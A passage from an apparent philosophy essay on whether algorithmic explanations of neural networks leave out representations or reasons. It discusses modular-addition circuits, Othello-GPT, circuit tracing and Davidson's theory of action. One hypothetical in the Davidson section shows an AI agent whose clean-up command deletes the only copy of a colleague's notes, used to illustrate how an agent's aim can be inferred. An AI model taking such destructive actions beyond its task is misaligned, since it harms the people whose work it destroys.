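sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

Without the rounding above, the results are 0.93 and 0.38, the cosine and sine of 22.3°, which is the angle of 7 on the circle. The network's attention heads and a layer of simple units approximate the products, as no part of the network multiplies two activations exactly.

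In the last step, the network gives a score to every possible answer *c*. The score adds up one term for each frequency, with a weight α for each:

score(*c*) = Σ α*ₖ* cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The right answer scores highest because it makes every cosine equal to 1. One frequency would hardly be enough, since with *k* = 1 alone the right answer, 7, would score 1 and 8 would score 0.998. If we add *k* = 35 with the same weight, 7 scores 2 and 8 scores only 0.63, although 4 and 10 still score 1.89. Adding more frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the others.

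Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing components from the network. The network failed without the components at the five frequencies, and it worked at least as well without those at the other frequencies.

### Could we leave out the numbers?

Each step has a description that mentions numbers and another that doesn't. For the frequency *k* = 1, they are:

| Step | Description with numbers | Description without them |
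|---|---|---|
| Convert | 100 becomes an angle of 318.6° | When this input line is on, two activations are 0.75 and −0.66 |
| Combine | The angles of 100 and 20 add up | Products of the four activations give 0.93 and 0.38 |
| Score | 7 matches the sum best | This output line has the highest total, after multiplying 0.93 and 0.38 by its own two weights |

The right-hand column is enough to predict the answer. It leaves out which number each line stands for, but nothing in the network determines that. If we double every label modulo 113, the line we called 100 becomes 87, the line for 20 becomes 40 and the line for 7 becomes 14. The network still adds correctly, because 87 + 40 is 127, which is 14 modulo 113. Multiplying the labels by any other number from 1 to 112 also works, so there are 112 consistent ways to read the same weights. The reading we use comes from the software that switches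 on a particular line when someone types "100". So the network fails Sprevak's condition that a representation's content must be its own, at least for the number 100.

The pattern of the sums, however, is the same under every reading. Each pair of input lines has one correct output line, and the table of correct lines has the same structure as a set of rotations around a circle. The network gets its sums right because its activations have that structure too. Someone who avoids representations can say all this, since it is a mathematical fact about a table and some activations. But the right-hand column doesn't include it, and without it we could follow every operation and not see why the answers are correct.

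Ramsey would probably go further. We explain how the network adds by dividing addition into smaller calculations with sines and cosines. This is the first of the two uses he accepts, so the inputs and outputs of those calculations should count as representations. But they would have only the mathematical content that Egan allows in her theory of computation, and a defender of algorithmic explanation can accept that without accepting anything like a belief.

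### The clock and the pizza

Other networks add in another way. Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the Clock and found a rival, the Pizza, in networks whose attention gives equal weight to both inputs. The Pizza takes the average of the two points on the circle, which lies halfway between them:

½(cos *A* + cos *B*, sin *A* + sin *B*) = cos((*A* − *B*)/2) · (cos((*A* + *B*)/2), sin((*A* + *B*)/2))

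For 100 and 20, the midpoint lies in the direction 11.15°, half of 22.3°. For 60 and 60, which also add up to 7 modulo 113, it lies in the opposite direction, at 191.15°. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the network can find the answer from the line.

In the Pizza, the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers. For 100 and 20 it is 0.61 of the radius. For two nearly opposite points it is close to zero, so that frequency gives almost no information and the network has to depend on other frequencies. In the Clock, the difference between the numbers doesn't matter. Zhong and colleagues used this contrast to tell which method a network had learned, and also found networks that combined several versions. Researchers can test the different predictions of the Clock and the Pizza,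 which they can't do with the thousands of rival explanations of the XOR network.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja, Letourneau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Because 113 is prime, it doesn't divide into equal groups in this way, but each frequency puts some numbers close together on its circle. At *k* = 35, for example, 7 is next to 49 and 78, which are far from it at *k* = 1. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and together a few leave only one candidate. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock,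 and their experiments matched this prediction.

Their account is more abstract than the Clock or the Pizza, but it relies no more on content than they do. It describes which groups of inputs activate which units, and Ramsey would call such units receptors.

### Probes and interventions

Numbers are a difficult case for deciding what a network represents, because it's hard to separate a number from its role in arithmetic. Researchers have therefore also looked for representations of things outside the calculation, mostly with probes and interventions.

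Millière and Buckner (2024) use an analogy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* to explain why a successful probe proves little by itself. If block letters spelling a word are thrown into a pond, someone with a good enough instrument might be able to work out the word from the ripples. But the pond doesn't represent the word, because nothing in the pond uses the information the ripples carry.

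Researchers intervene on a network's activations to find out whether it uses the information. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how to combine a probe with an intervention in a model that has to choose between "is" and "are". The probe first learns to tell from the activations whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researchers then remove that information and leave the rest. If the model starts choosing the wrong verb forms, it was using the information.

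They add a test for misrepresentation. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe's output is "plural", and shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, this is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. But to call this an error, and not just an unusual cause of an unusual output, we need to know what the state is for. Many philosophers look for the answer in the state's history. Training keeps the states that help a network do its task, so a state can acquire the function of carrying a certain piece of information.

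By these standards, even the governor's arms might count as a representation. They carry information about the speed, the valve uses it, and Watt designed them for that purpose. If a rusty hinge held the arms too low, they would misrepresent the speed. The best-known attempt to find a network that meets Ramsey's stricter standard concerns a board game.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in millions of random legal games. The network received only the names of the squares played, without the board, the disc colours or the rules. After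 training, the moves it predicted were almost always legal.

A network might predict moves by storing which moves tend to follow which. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white, and the probes succeeded for nearly all squares. They then changed the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square, and looked at the network's predictions.

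For example, suppose a row starts with a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because doing so traps the white disc. If the researchers change the middle disc to black in the activations, that move should stop being legal, unless it traps discs in another direction. The list of moves in the input hasn't changed and still implies a white disc. In their tests, the predicted moves mostly changed to those that were legal on the altered board. This happened even with boards that no legal game could produce, which a memory of common sequences wouldn't explain.

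Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, so a sceptic could suspect that the probes computed part of the result instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that a simple linear probe was enough if it classified squares as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, rather than "black" and "white". This makes sense for a network that has to predict both sides' moves. But Friedman and Duede take it as a warning, because the result depends heavily on how researchers label the squares. A probe can only find categories that someone has thought of, and the network might use different ones.

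We could describe all this without mentioning a board, by saying that adding a certain list of numbers to the activations lowers the score of one output line and raises another's. We could even replace the board with 64 variables that each take three values, together with rules for which output lines should score highly. As with the adding network, the internal facts don't determine every label. Turning the whole board by 180° leaves the starting position looking the same and keeps every legal game legal, so a state that stands for one corner could just as well stand for the opposite one. We can tell which corner it stands for only from its connection to the names in the game records.

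Even so, these states do much more than the governor's arms. Changing one disc can make one move legal and another illegal, depending on the discs around it. Together, the states work as a model of the board, and the model's parts stand in for the squares. This is the second use Ramsey accepts. An account that gave only the effects of each change would be a very long list, and it wouldn't explain why those effects follow the rules of Othello.

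### A model or a collection of rules?

Later studies of Othello-GPT, however, suggest that it has no single compact procedure for tracking the board, according to Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey. It seems to have a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that work separately and sometimes conflict, but together give a prediction that is usually right. For example, one rule might apply only when a player has just moved to a particular corner and the next square holds an opposing disc, and another might cover nearly the same situation one row down.

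This finding counts against the claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello as a person would write them, but less against the claim that it represents the board. The network could use the local rules to work out the colour of each square, and the interventions show that its later steps use the result. An accurate record of the board would still represent it, even if many odd little rules produced that record. But if the rules led directly from recent moves to legal moves, with no record of the squares in between, the network would have no representation of the board for the explanation to leave out. Both kinds of network might make the same predictions, so researchers can only tell them apart by examining the intermediate steps.

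Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested more directly whether networks that predict well have learned a model of the world that produced the data. They took a trained network, briefly trained it further on a small new task whose answers depended only on the state of that world, and checked how it handled new cases. A network that had learned the right model should treat two situations alike when, and only when, they correspond to the same state of the world.

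One of their networks learned to predict the orbits of planets very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it did not arrive at Newton's law of gravity. The formula that best described its answers made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems were in the sample. In Othello, networks that had to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong, but the wrong boards tended to allow the same next moves as the right ones.

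The Othello result suggests that some of the network's states may track which moves are currently legal, and only as much of the board as that requires. This would be a sensible result of training, because the network can go back to the full list of moves at every turn and work out what it needs. It is also compatible with the interventions by Li and colleagues, who judged success by the legal moves the network predicted. So the network probably represents something about the game, but it may be less than the full board.

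### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Studies of individual networks leave open whether a more capable system could do without representations of its world. Richens, Abel, Bellot and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, for any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can watch its choices can work out from them how its environment behaves.

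The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe fully, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must not change over time. The agent must also accept goals with many steps, and for every such goal up to a certain length, its chance of success must be close to the best possible.

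A robot on a slippery floor illustrates the proof. Each step forward succeeds with an unknown probability *p*. We offer the robot a choice between two goals for its next 100 attempts: to succeed more than *r* times, or to succeed at most *r* times. A capable robot chooses the first goal when *r* is small and the second when *r* is large. If it switches when *r* is about 70, *p* must be about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action gives a full table of probabilities. The estimates get better as the goals get longer and worse as the agent becomes less reliable. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent whose goals extend only to the next step doesn't need to contain such a model.

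In this theorem, an agent "contains" a model if we can extract the model from the agent's choices, without looking inside it. A gigantic table that listed the right action for every goal and state would satisfy the theorem, and we could extract *p* from it, although no entry in the table stands for *p*. In Millière and Buckner's terms, the theorem shows that the agent's behaviour carries the information, but it doesn't show that an internal state carries it and that the agent uses it. The assumptions are also demanding. Othello-GPT doesn't take goals, and few real agents come close to the best possible result on every goal of a given length. The theorem makes it less likely that a very general agent could do without a model, because a table of that size would be impossible to store, but it doesn't prove that the agent has a model in its activations.

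### When is nothing left out?

An algorithmic account can explain a network's outputs without mentioning representations. Representations become relevant when we want to explain why the network *succeeds*, for instance why its sums are right or its moves legal. According to Millière and Buckner, a match between internal states and the world gives those states content only if the system's success depends on the match.

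An algorithmic account therefore omits no representations if the network's success doesn't depend on any such match. To show this, researchers would have to find that none of the network's states carries information about the relevant features, or that changing those states doesn't affect the behaviour the way changing the features would. On Ramsey's stricter view, a network could also lack representations if all its states worked as relays, like the governor's arms.

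The adding network probably came close to this early in training. It first memorized the roughly 3,800 sums in its training data and did badly on others, and it came to rely on the circle only later. While it depended on memory, a list of those sums with their stored answers would have explained all its successes, and saying that some state stood for a number would have added nothing. Such a list could no longer explain all its successes once the network could answer sums it had never seen.

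A defender of algorithmic explanation can deal with the later network by adding that the positions on the circle correspond to the pattern of correct sums, that the later steps depend on those positions, and that training kept this arrangement because it reduced errors. An algorithmic explanation may include these facts because they concern the network's structure, processing and history, and the defender can state them without saying that a state stands for anything. But anyone who accepts Millière and Buckner's conditions could work out from these facts what the states represent, up to the choice of labels, so the explanation would leave out little more than the word "representation".

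## Can people understand an algorithmic explanation?

Chalmers's first objection is that an algorithmic explanation of all of a system's behaviour "may be very hard for limited humans such as us to comprehend". Whether that is true depends partly on the reader. An explanation that one person can't follow may be clear to someone who has more training or better software, or who is satisfied with less detail.

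He defines interpretability as explaining what AI systems do in terms people can understand, and he counts work on algorithms as one branch of it, so he must accept that people can understand some algorithmic explanations. He also says that a patient who wants to know why a program diagnosed a disease needs an explanation without technical terms, whereas a researcher can use a technical one. The charge is therefore most plausible when the reader isn't a specialist or the explanation covers everything a large system does, and least plausible when a specialist is studying a small network. For example, the trigonometry behind the network that adds on a circle takes about a page.

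### Tracing an answer through a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a reader learns very little from a list of active units. The paper's method, called circuit tracing, starts from this problem.

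The researchers therefore train a more readable network to stand in for part of the original. This replacement model keeps the attention heads but swaps the layers of simple units for a much larger set of units called features. It is trained to match the original layers' outputs while keeping few features active at once. Keeping few active makes the model more readable, because a feature that is rarely active often responds to something a person can recognize, such as mentions of Texas. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, that the largest replacement for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active for each token, or piece of text.

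The replacement model only approximates the original. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the original answered correctly but without much confidence, the two models' top prediction for the next token matched only half the time. To explain a single answer, the researchers add a correction wherever the two models differ and keep the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, but it may reach that output by different steps.

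They draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how strongly one node affects another:

effect of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

Because attention is fixed, the effects on a feature add up. Suppose two features with activations of 4 and 3 feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Their effects are 2 and −0.6, so the third feature receives 1.4 and becomes active if that is above its threshold.

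In one example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote the answer "Austin". A second path leads directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the longer path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

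### The cost of reading the graph

This explanation is easy to follow only after a lot of simplification. Ameisen and colleagues say that the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes the nodes that have little influence on the answer. The reduced graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

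They also show what happens when they remove more or fewer nodes from the graph for a made-up acronym. The completeness score is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A reader could take in 27 nodes on a single page, but that graph leaves more than 40% of those inputs unexplained.

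According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts with only tens of words. Each graph also explains just one token of output. A 500-token reply would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, if every token needed its own graph and three hours of reading. Neighbouring graphs would overlap, so the real figure would probably be lower, but nobody could check a system's everyday output this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, reports that most methods for finding circuits still explain a single token, and that it remains hard to summarize the computation behind behaviour that spans many tokens.

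Hours of work don't always lead to understanding. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes showed only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also judged what counted as satisfying themselves, and chose their case studies from the successes.

Some of the failures come from what the method leaves out. A graph doesn't explain why an attention head attended to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the model attended to it. In another case, the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, and almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were corrections that nobody could interpret.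 Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model may answer a question partly because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

### Labels and shortcuts

People can read a graph largely because its features have been labelled. Labels such as "Texas" and "capital" name what features stand for, so a graph that uses them is not an algorithmic explanation in the strict sense. A defender of algorithmic explanation could reply that the labels are only abbreviations, since researchers choose them by looking at the texts that activate a feature and the outputs it makes more likely, and a strict account may include both. But reading a list of texts in place of every label would take far more than a few hours, so in practice content helps people understand these graphs. The labels in the Dallas example are about cities and states, and none refers to a belief or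 a goal.

A clear label can still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features for addition from text examples alone. They found these mistakes by checking the features on every sum in a fixed range. They expect the problem to be worse in areas such as refusals, where no complete check is possible. Labels can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. The natural label "say 'during'" therefore covers several narrower features.

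The design of the replacement model can also make a process look simpler than it is. Each feature in it can affect all later layers directly, which shortens the paths through the graph. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 in a replacement whose features affect only their own layer. In a similar example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other in a chain across the layers of the second kind of replacement, but this chain was missing from the shorter graph. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model contains such a chain, the more readable graph is less faithful.

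The researchers check their graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts. The predictions match the effects fairly well one layer later, but much less well over many layers. This suggests that readers can trust the broad steps, such as Dallas to Texas to Austin, more than the details.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

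*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring understanding by the length of the proof it allows, rather than by whether a reader feels satisfied. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it does its task well without running it on every input, and a better understanding makes a shorter proof possible.

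Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them would prove how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works.

The networks use a simple method. Their single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so for the numbers 9, 10, 11 and 12 the head gives about 71% of its attention to 12, 21% to 11, 6% to 10 and 2% to 9. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Using these facts in a proof, a person can check only inputs with at most three different numbers and derive a guarantee for the rest.

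| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's parts separately and ignore order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because the explanation is incomplete, and a proof has to allow for the worst damage the unexplained parts could do. Those parts look like small amounts of noise and do little damage in practice, but the worst possible damage grows quickly as the noise passes through more components. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge for the method.

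The explanation "It attends to the biggest number and copies it" is easy to understand, and the table shows how much of the network's success follows from it. Circuit tracing leaves that to the researcher's judgement. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to the paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

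Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could in principle produce them automatically from a crosscoder, a readable stand-in that describes many layers with one set of features. For a full model, however, the errors are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything, partly because features have joint effects that an explanation of each feature on its own misses.

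The same paper added a penalty during training to try to reduce these joint effects in a small language model that writes children's stories. With the penalty, the most important feature at each unit alone preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in one layer, compared with 10% without it. A stronger penalty made the features more independent, but the crosscoder then lost half its original accuracy in that layer. As with the acronym graph, a simpler account covered less of what the model does.

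A short proof can be hard for people to understand. It may need difficult mathematics, whereas the much longer proof that runs the network on every input consists of trivial steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging explanations by the length of their descriptions, but it concedes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so are a poor model of human readers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Compact proofs therefore measure how much of a network's performance an explanation accounts for, but we need another test to find out who can follow it.

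### The dispute over reverse engineering

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that research on mechanisms depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that when a network succeeds on new data, people can understand the algorithm it has learned. The adding network is an example in its favour. If the principle were false for large models, better software would not be enough to answer Chalmers's charge, because people would be unable to understand the algorithm itself.

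In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against trying to understand AI systems from the bottom up, because systems this complex probably can't be reduced to an account that a person could grasp. They would start instead from larger patterns in a network's representations. Their pessimism gets some support from Lindsey and colleagues, whose most consistent finding was that even simple answers depend on complicated mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe these mechanisms faithfully. But the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer requires only representations, and not beliefs and desires.

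Neel Nanda, who led the study of the adding network, has also moved away from complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and his colleagues propose judging research by whether it helps with concrete problems. People might be able to meet this lower standard of understanding. An engineer who wants to stop a model from giving one kind of wrong answer needs to understand only the part that produces it, but would still be unable to explain everything the system does. Understanding a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* finds a clear gap between the two.

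One reply to the pessimists is that developers could build networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most weights forced to zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks became smaller and easier to follow. However, the models were small, and somewhat less capable than ordinary networks of the same size. The results are good evidence that the difficulty comes partly from how developers usually train networks. Sparse training doesn't help explain an existing model unless a sparse network can faithfully stand in for it, which brings back the problems of replacement models.

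Another reply is that AI systems could interpret the explanation for us. Anthropic suggests that AI may help researchers make sense of circuits, and Ameisen and colleagues wonder whether it might one day be enough for an AI system to understand the features. In early 2025 they found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but AI systems have improved a great deal since, so that comparison may be out of date.

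But Chalmers's charge is about human readers. If an AI system reads a graph with a million arrows and reports that the model found the state before the capital, people can understand the report but have to trust that it matches the graph. Mathematicians were in a similar position in 1976, when a computer checked the many cases in the proof that four colours are enough for any map. They could know that the theorem was true even though they couldn't follow every case. An AI reader might likewise give us good reason to trust an explanation that nobody fully understands. It could also find a simpler explanation that researchers had missed, which would answer the charge directly.

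### Sentences about goals

"It wants to win" can be only four words long and still make sense to a child because readers already know a great deal about how people who want things behave. "It runs a tree search" is almost as short, and a programmer can learn just as much from it. Counting words therefore doesn't measure how much a reader must already know to understand an explanation. Chalmers's argument is strongest for ordinary users, who know about wanting but not about tree searches.

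People also use this knowledge where it doesn't apply. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as living beings that chased, fought or hid from one another. These descriptions were easy to produce and follow, and they summarized the movements well, but the shapes had no goals. An explanation of a machine that people find natural may have the same fault.

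It is also unfair to compare a complete record of a network's activations with one sentence about its goal, because the sentence leaves out almost everything. A complete log of the network's attitudes would also be long. Haiku has about 235 active features per token, or more than 100,000 activations over a 500-token reply. Even if only one in a hundred corresponded to an attitude, the log would have over a thousand entries. Chalmers sensibly wants the log to contain mainly the most relevant attitudes, but researchers make the same kind of selection when they reduce a graph to its 27 most influential nodes.

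To compare algorithmic explanations fairly with explanations in terms of goals, we would give two groups of readers the same amount of time with explanations of the same behaviour, then ask them to predict something new. One group might learn that the model is trying to name the right capital, and the other might see the Dallas graph. Both could probably predict the answer to a question about Oakland. Only the second group would have a reason to expect "Sacramento" when researchers switch on the California features during the question about Dallas. The first group might do better on a question worded so differently that the model uses other features to answer it. The studies of circuit tracing and compact proofs show how much effort algorithmic explanations take, but they did not make this comparison, so they don't show whether explanations in terms of goals give readers more understanding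 for the same effort.

### Pseudocode

Programmers often describe an algorithm in pseudocode, a list of steps in ordinary language that is precise enough to turn into a program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations of networks to take roughly this form, with enough detail that someone could run them. For the networks that pick the largest number, two steps are almost enough:

1. Give each number a weight, about 3.4 times as large for every step up, so that larger numbers count for more.
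2. Output the number with the most weight.

This explanation is easy to understand and doesn't refer to beliefs or goals. For small networks like these, pseudocode answers the first objection. The pseudocode refers to numbers, but we could refer to input lines in a fixed order instead.

For the Dallas question, the pseudocode would be "find the state that contains the city, find that state's capital, and output it". This algorithm is much harder to describe without mentioning what the network's internal states stand for, but the description still doesn't include what the model believes or wants. The difficulty of understanding an algorithm is therefore a better argument for mentioning representations than for mentioning attitudes.

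The steps are also not quite faithful, because they omit the direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes, sometimes competing, for almost every prompt they studied. Accurate pseudocode for a large model would have to include these routes and how much each contributes, and it would gradually become as hard to read as the graph.

Perfect pseudocode may explain a procedure without making each result understandable. The rules of a chess program that searches ahead fit into a few lines. A person can learn them in minutes and still be unable to follow a search through a million positions that ends in Qf8. An entry in Chalmers's log, such as the judgement that Qf8 will probably win, is much easier to understand, but a reader who wanted to know how the program reached that judgement would have to go back to the search.

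## Does an algorithmic explanation say why a system acted?

Chalmers's second objection is that an algorithmic explanation may predict what an AI system does but "will not tell us *why* the system performed those actions". Such an explanation gives the causes of an action very well, so the objection can't be about causes. People who ask why may also want to know why the system took one action rather than another, and an algorithmic explanation can often show that too.

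### Causes and difference-makers

The smoke alarm with one hidden unit rings when there is smoke and no other alarm is ringing yet. An engineer can explain what caused it to ring by giving the inputs (1,0), the weights, the hidden value *h* = 1 and the output *y* = 2. That covers everything inside the device that produced the ring, but it may not tell a tenant why the alarm rang today and not yesterday. If the air was clear yesterday, the answer is the smoke. If there was smoke yesterday too, but a neighbour's alarm was already ringing, the answer is that no other alarm was ringing today. The right explanation of the same ring therefore depends on what the tenant is comparing it with.

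A difference-maker can also be less specific than the cause. The device acts if 3*h* − 1 is above 0, that is, whenever *h* is above ⅓. If the engineer changed *h* from 1 to 0.5 by hand, the bell would still ring. Pettit's *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem* defines a higher-level property as "programming for" an effect if the lower-level state that realizes it brings about the effect, and any other state that could have realized it would have done so too. The property makes a difference if, in addition, its absence would program for the effect not happening. Being above ⅓ therefore makes a difference to the ring, but being exactly 1 only programs for it, because the bell would also ring at 0.5.

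Researchers swap activations in a network to find out what makes a difference to its output, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Texas and California features. An account of that experiment explains why the model answered "Sacramento" and not "Austin" without mentioning anything the model believed or wanted. The objection that an algorithmic explanation doesn't say why a system acted therefore still applies only when "why" means the system's reasons.

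### What makes something a reason

The usual starting point is Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). According to Davidson, a reason explains an action by showing something the agent saw, or thought he saw, in it. The reason consists of an attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind (such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge) and a belief that this action is of that kind. People usually mention only one of the two. A man who says he is pulling weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn doesn't need to add that he thinks weeding will help.

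The reason need not be a good one. Someone might have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint and finally give in to it without ever thinking it worth doing. His reason makes the action understandable only in the weak sense that he saw something in its favour.

Reasons also depend on how we describe the action. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He has done one thing, which we can describe in four ways. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it was not a reason for alerting the prowler.

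The same problem arises when an AI agent runs a clean-up command that frees disk space but also deletes the only copy of a colleague's notes. Both results followed from the same activations, so listing the activations does not show which result the agent was aiming for. Researchers could find out more by changing the situation. If the agent no longer runs the command when the disk has plenty of room, but still runs it when the notes are stored elsewhere, it was probably trying to free space. This test identifies what makes a difference to the agent's behaviour, so someone who refuses to talk about aims can still run it and report the result.

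### Having a reason and acting on it

In 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson's paper with demolishing that consensus. His opponents, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, held that we explain an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, a driver approaching a turn knows he ought to signal and raises his arm. We understand the movement once we see it as signalling.

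Davidson agreed that reasons fit actions into patterns, but he pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. The driver might have raised his arm to wave to a friend. He would still fit the pattern, and he would still know that he ought to signal, but that knowledge would not be why he raised his arm. Davidson concluded that the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, his argument is that when a person has several reasons and acts on only one, there is no way other than causation to pick out the right one.

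Davidson later showed with another example that causation is not quite enough. A climber is holding a second man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the fall and would make sense of letting go, but he did not let go for that reason. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully specify the right kind of causation.

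*Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's account has made it harder to see what part the agent's own reasons play in explaining an action. Someone who takes an umbrella would normally give the rain as her reason, not her belief about the rain. Davidson himself noticed that "It will soothe your nerves" explains why he pours a friend a drink just as well as "I want to soothe your nerves" does. But he thought that a fact like this explains an action only if the agent believes it.

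If Davidson is broadly right, an AI system's reason for an action must make sense of the action and must have helped to produce it in the right way. An account of the weights and activations can show what caused the action but does not present it as sensible. A plausible story about what the system wanted makes sense of the action without showing that the want helped to cause it. To give the system's real reason, we need both the story and evidence about causes, which often comes from the kind of research that algorithmic explanations use.

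In *Two Projects for Understanding the Mind* (1997), Chater and Pickering argued that explanations by belief and desire justify behaviour, whereas computational explanations give its causes, and that no piece of behaviour has both kinds of explanation. For example, a woman might move house because she believes that her area is dangerous and that she can afford a better one. They thought a programmer could make her reasoning explicit only by writing down practically everything she knows, since any of it might be relevant. AI researchers had tried this and failed, so Chater and Pickering concluded that computational explanation works only where general knowledge plays no part.

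Chater and Pickering were wrong about what computers could do. Language models can now discuss whether to move house, drawing on a great deal of general knowledge, and they do it by computation. The same answer can therefore have both a justification and a computational cause. But nobody explicitly programmed that knowledge in, and nobody can yet trace all of it through a model, so Chater and Pickering may still be right that explaining this ability is very hard.

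### Does content have anything left to do?

Davidson's account requires beliefs and desires to cause actions. If the activations already cause everything the system does, it's hard to see what the content of a belief could contribute. Jaegwon Kim, an American philosopher, developed this worry into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. Suppose that a certain pattern of activations in a chess program amounts to the judgement that Qf8 will win. The argument then runs as follows:

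1. Having that content is not the same property as having that pattern of activations, because other patterns could have the same content.
2. The content depends on the physical facts, so it cannot change unless they do.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Here, the pattern and the circuitry are enough to produce the move.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other, separate cause, except in rare cases such as two bullets hitting a heart at once.

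It follows that the judgement does not cause the move by having the content it has. Critics have made a similar complaint about Davidson's later view that every mental event is also a physical event, but that strict laws cover events only under their physical descriptions. They said this left the mental with no causal power. Davidson replied that one event causes another no matter how we describe them.

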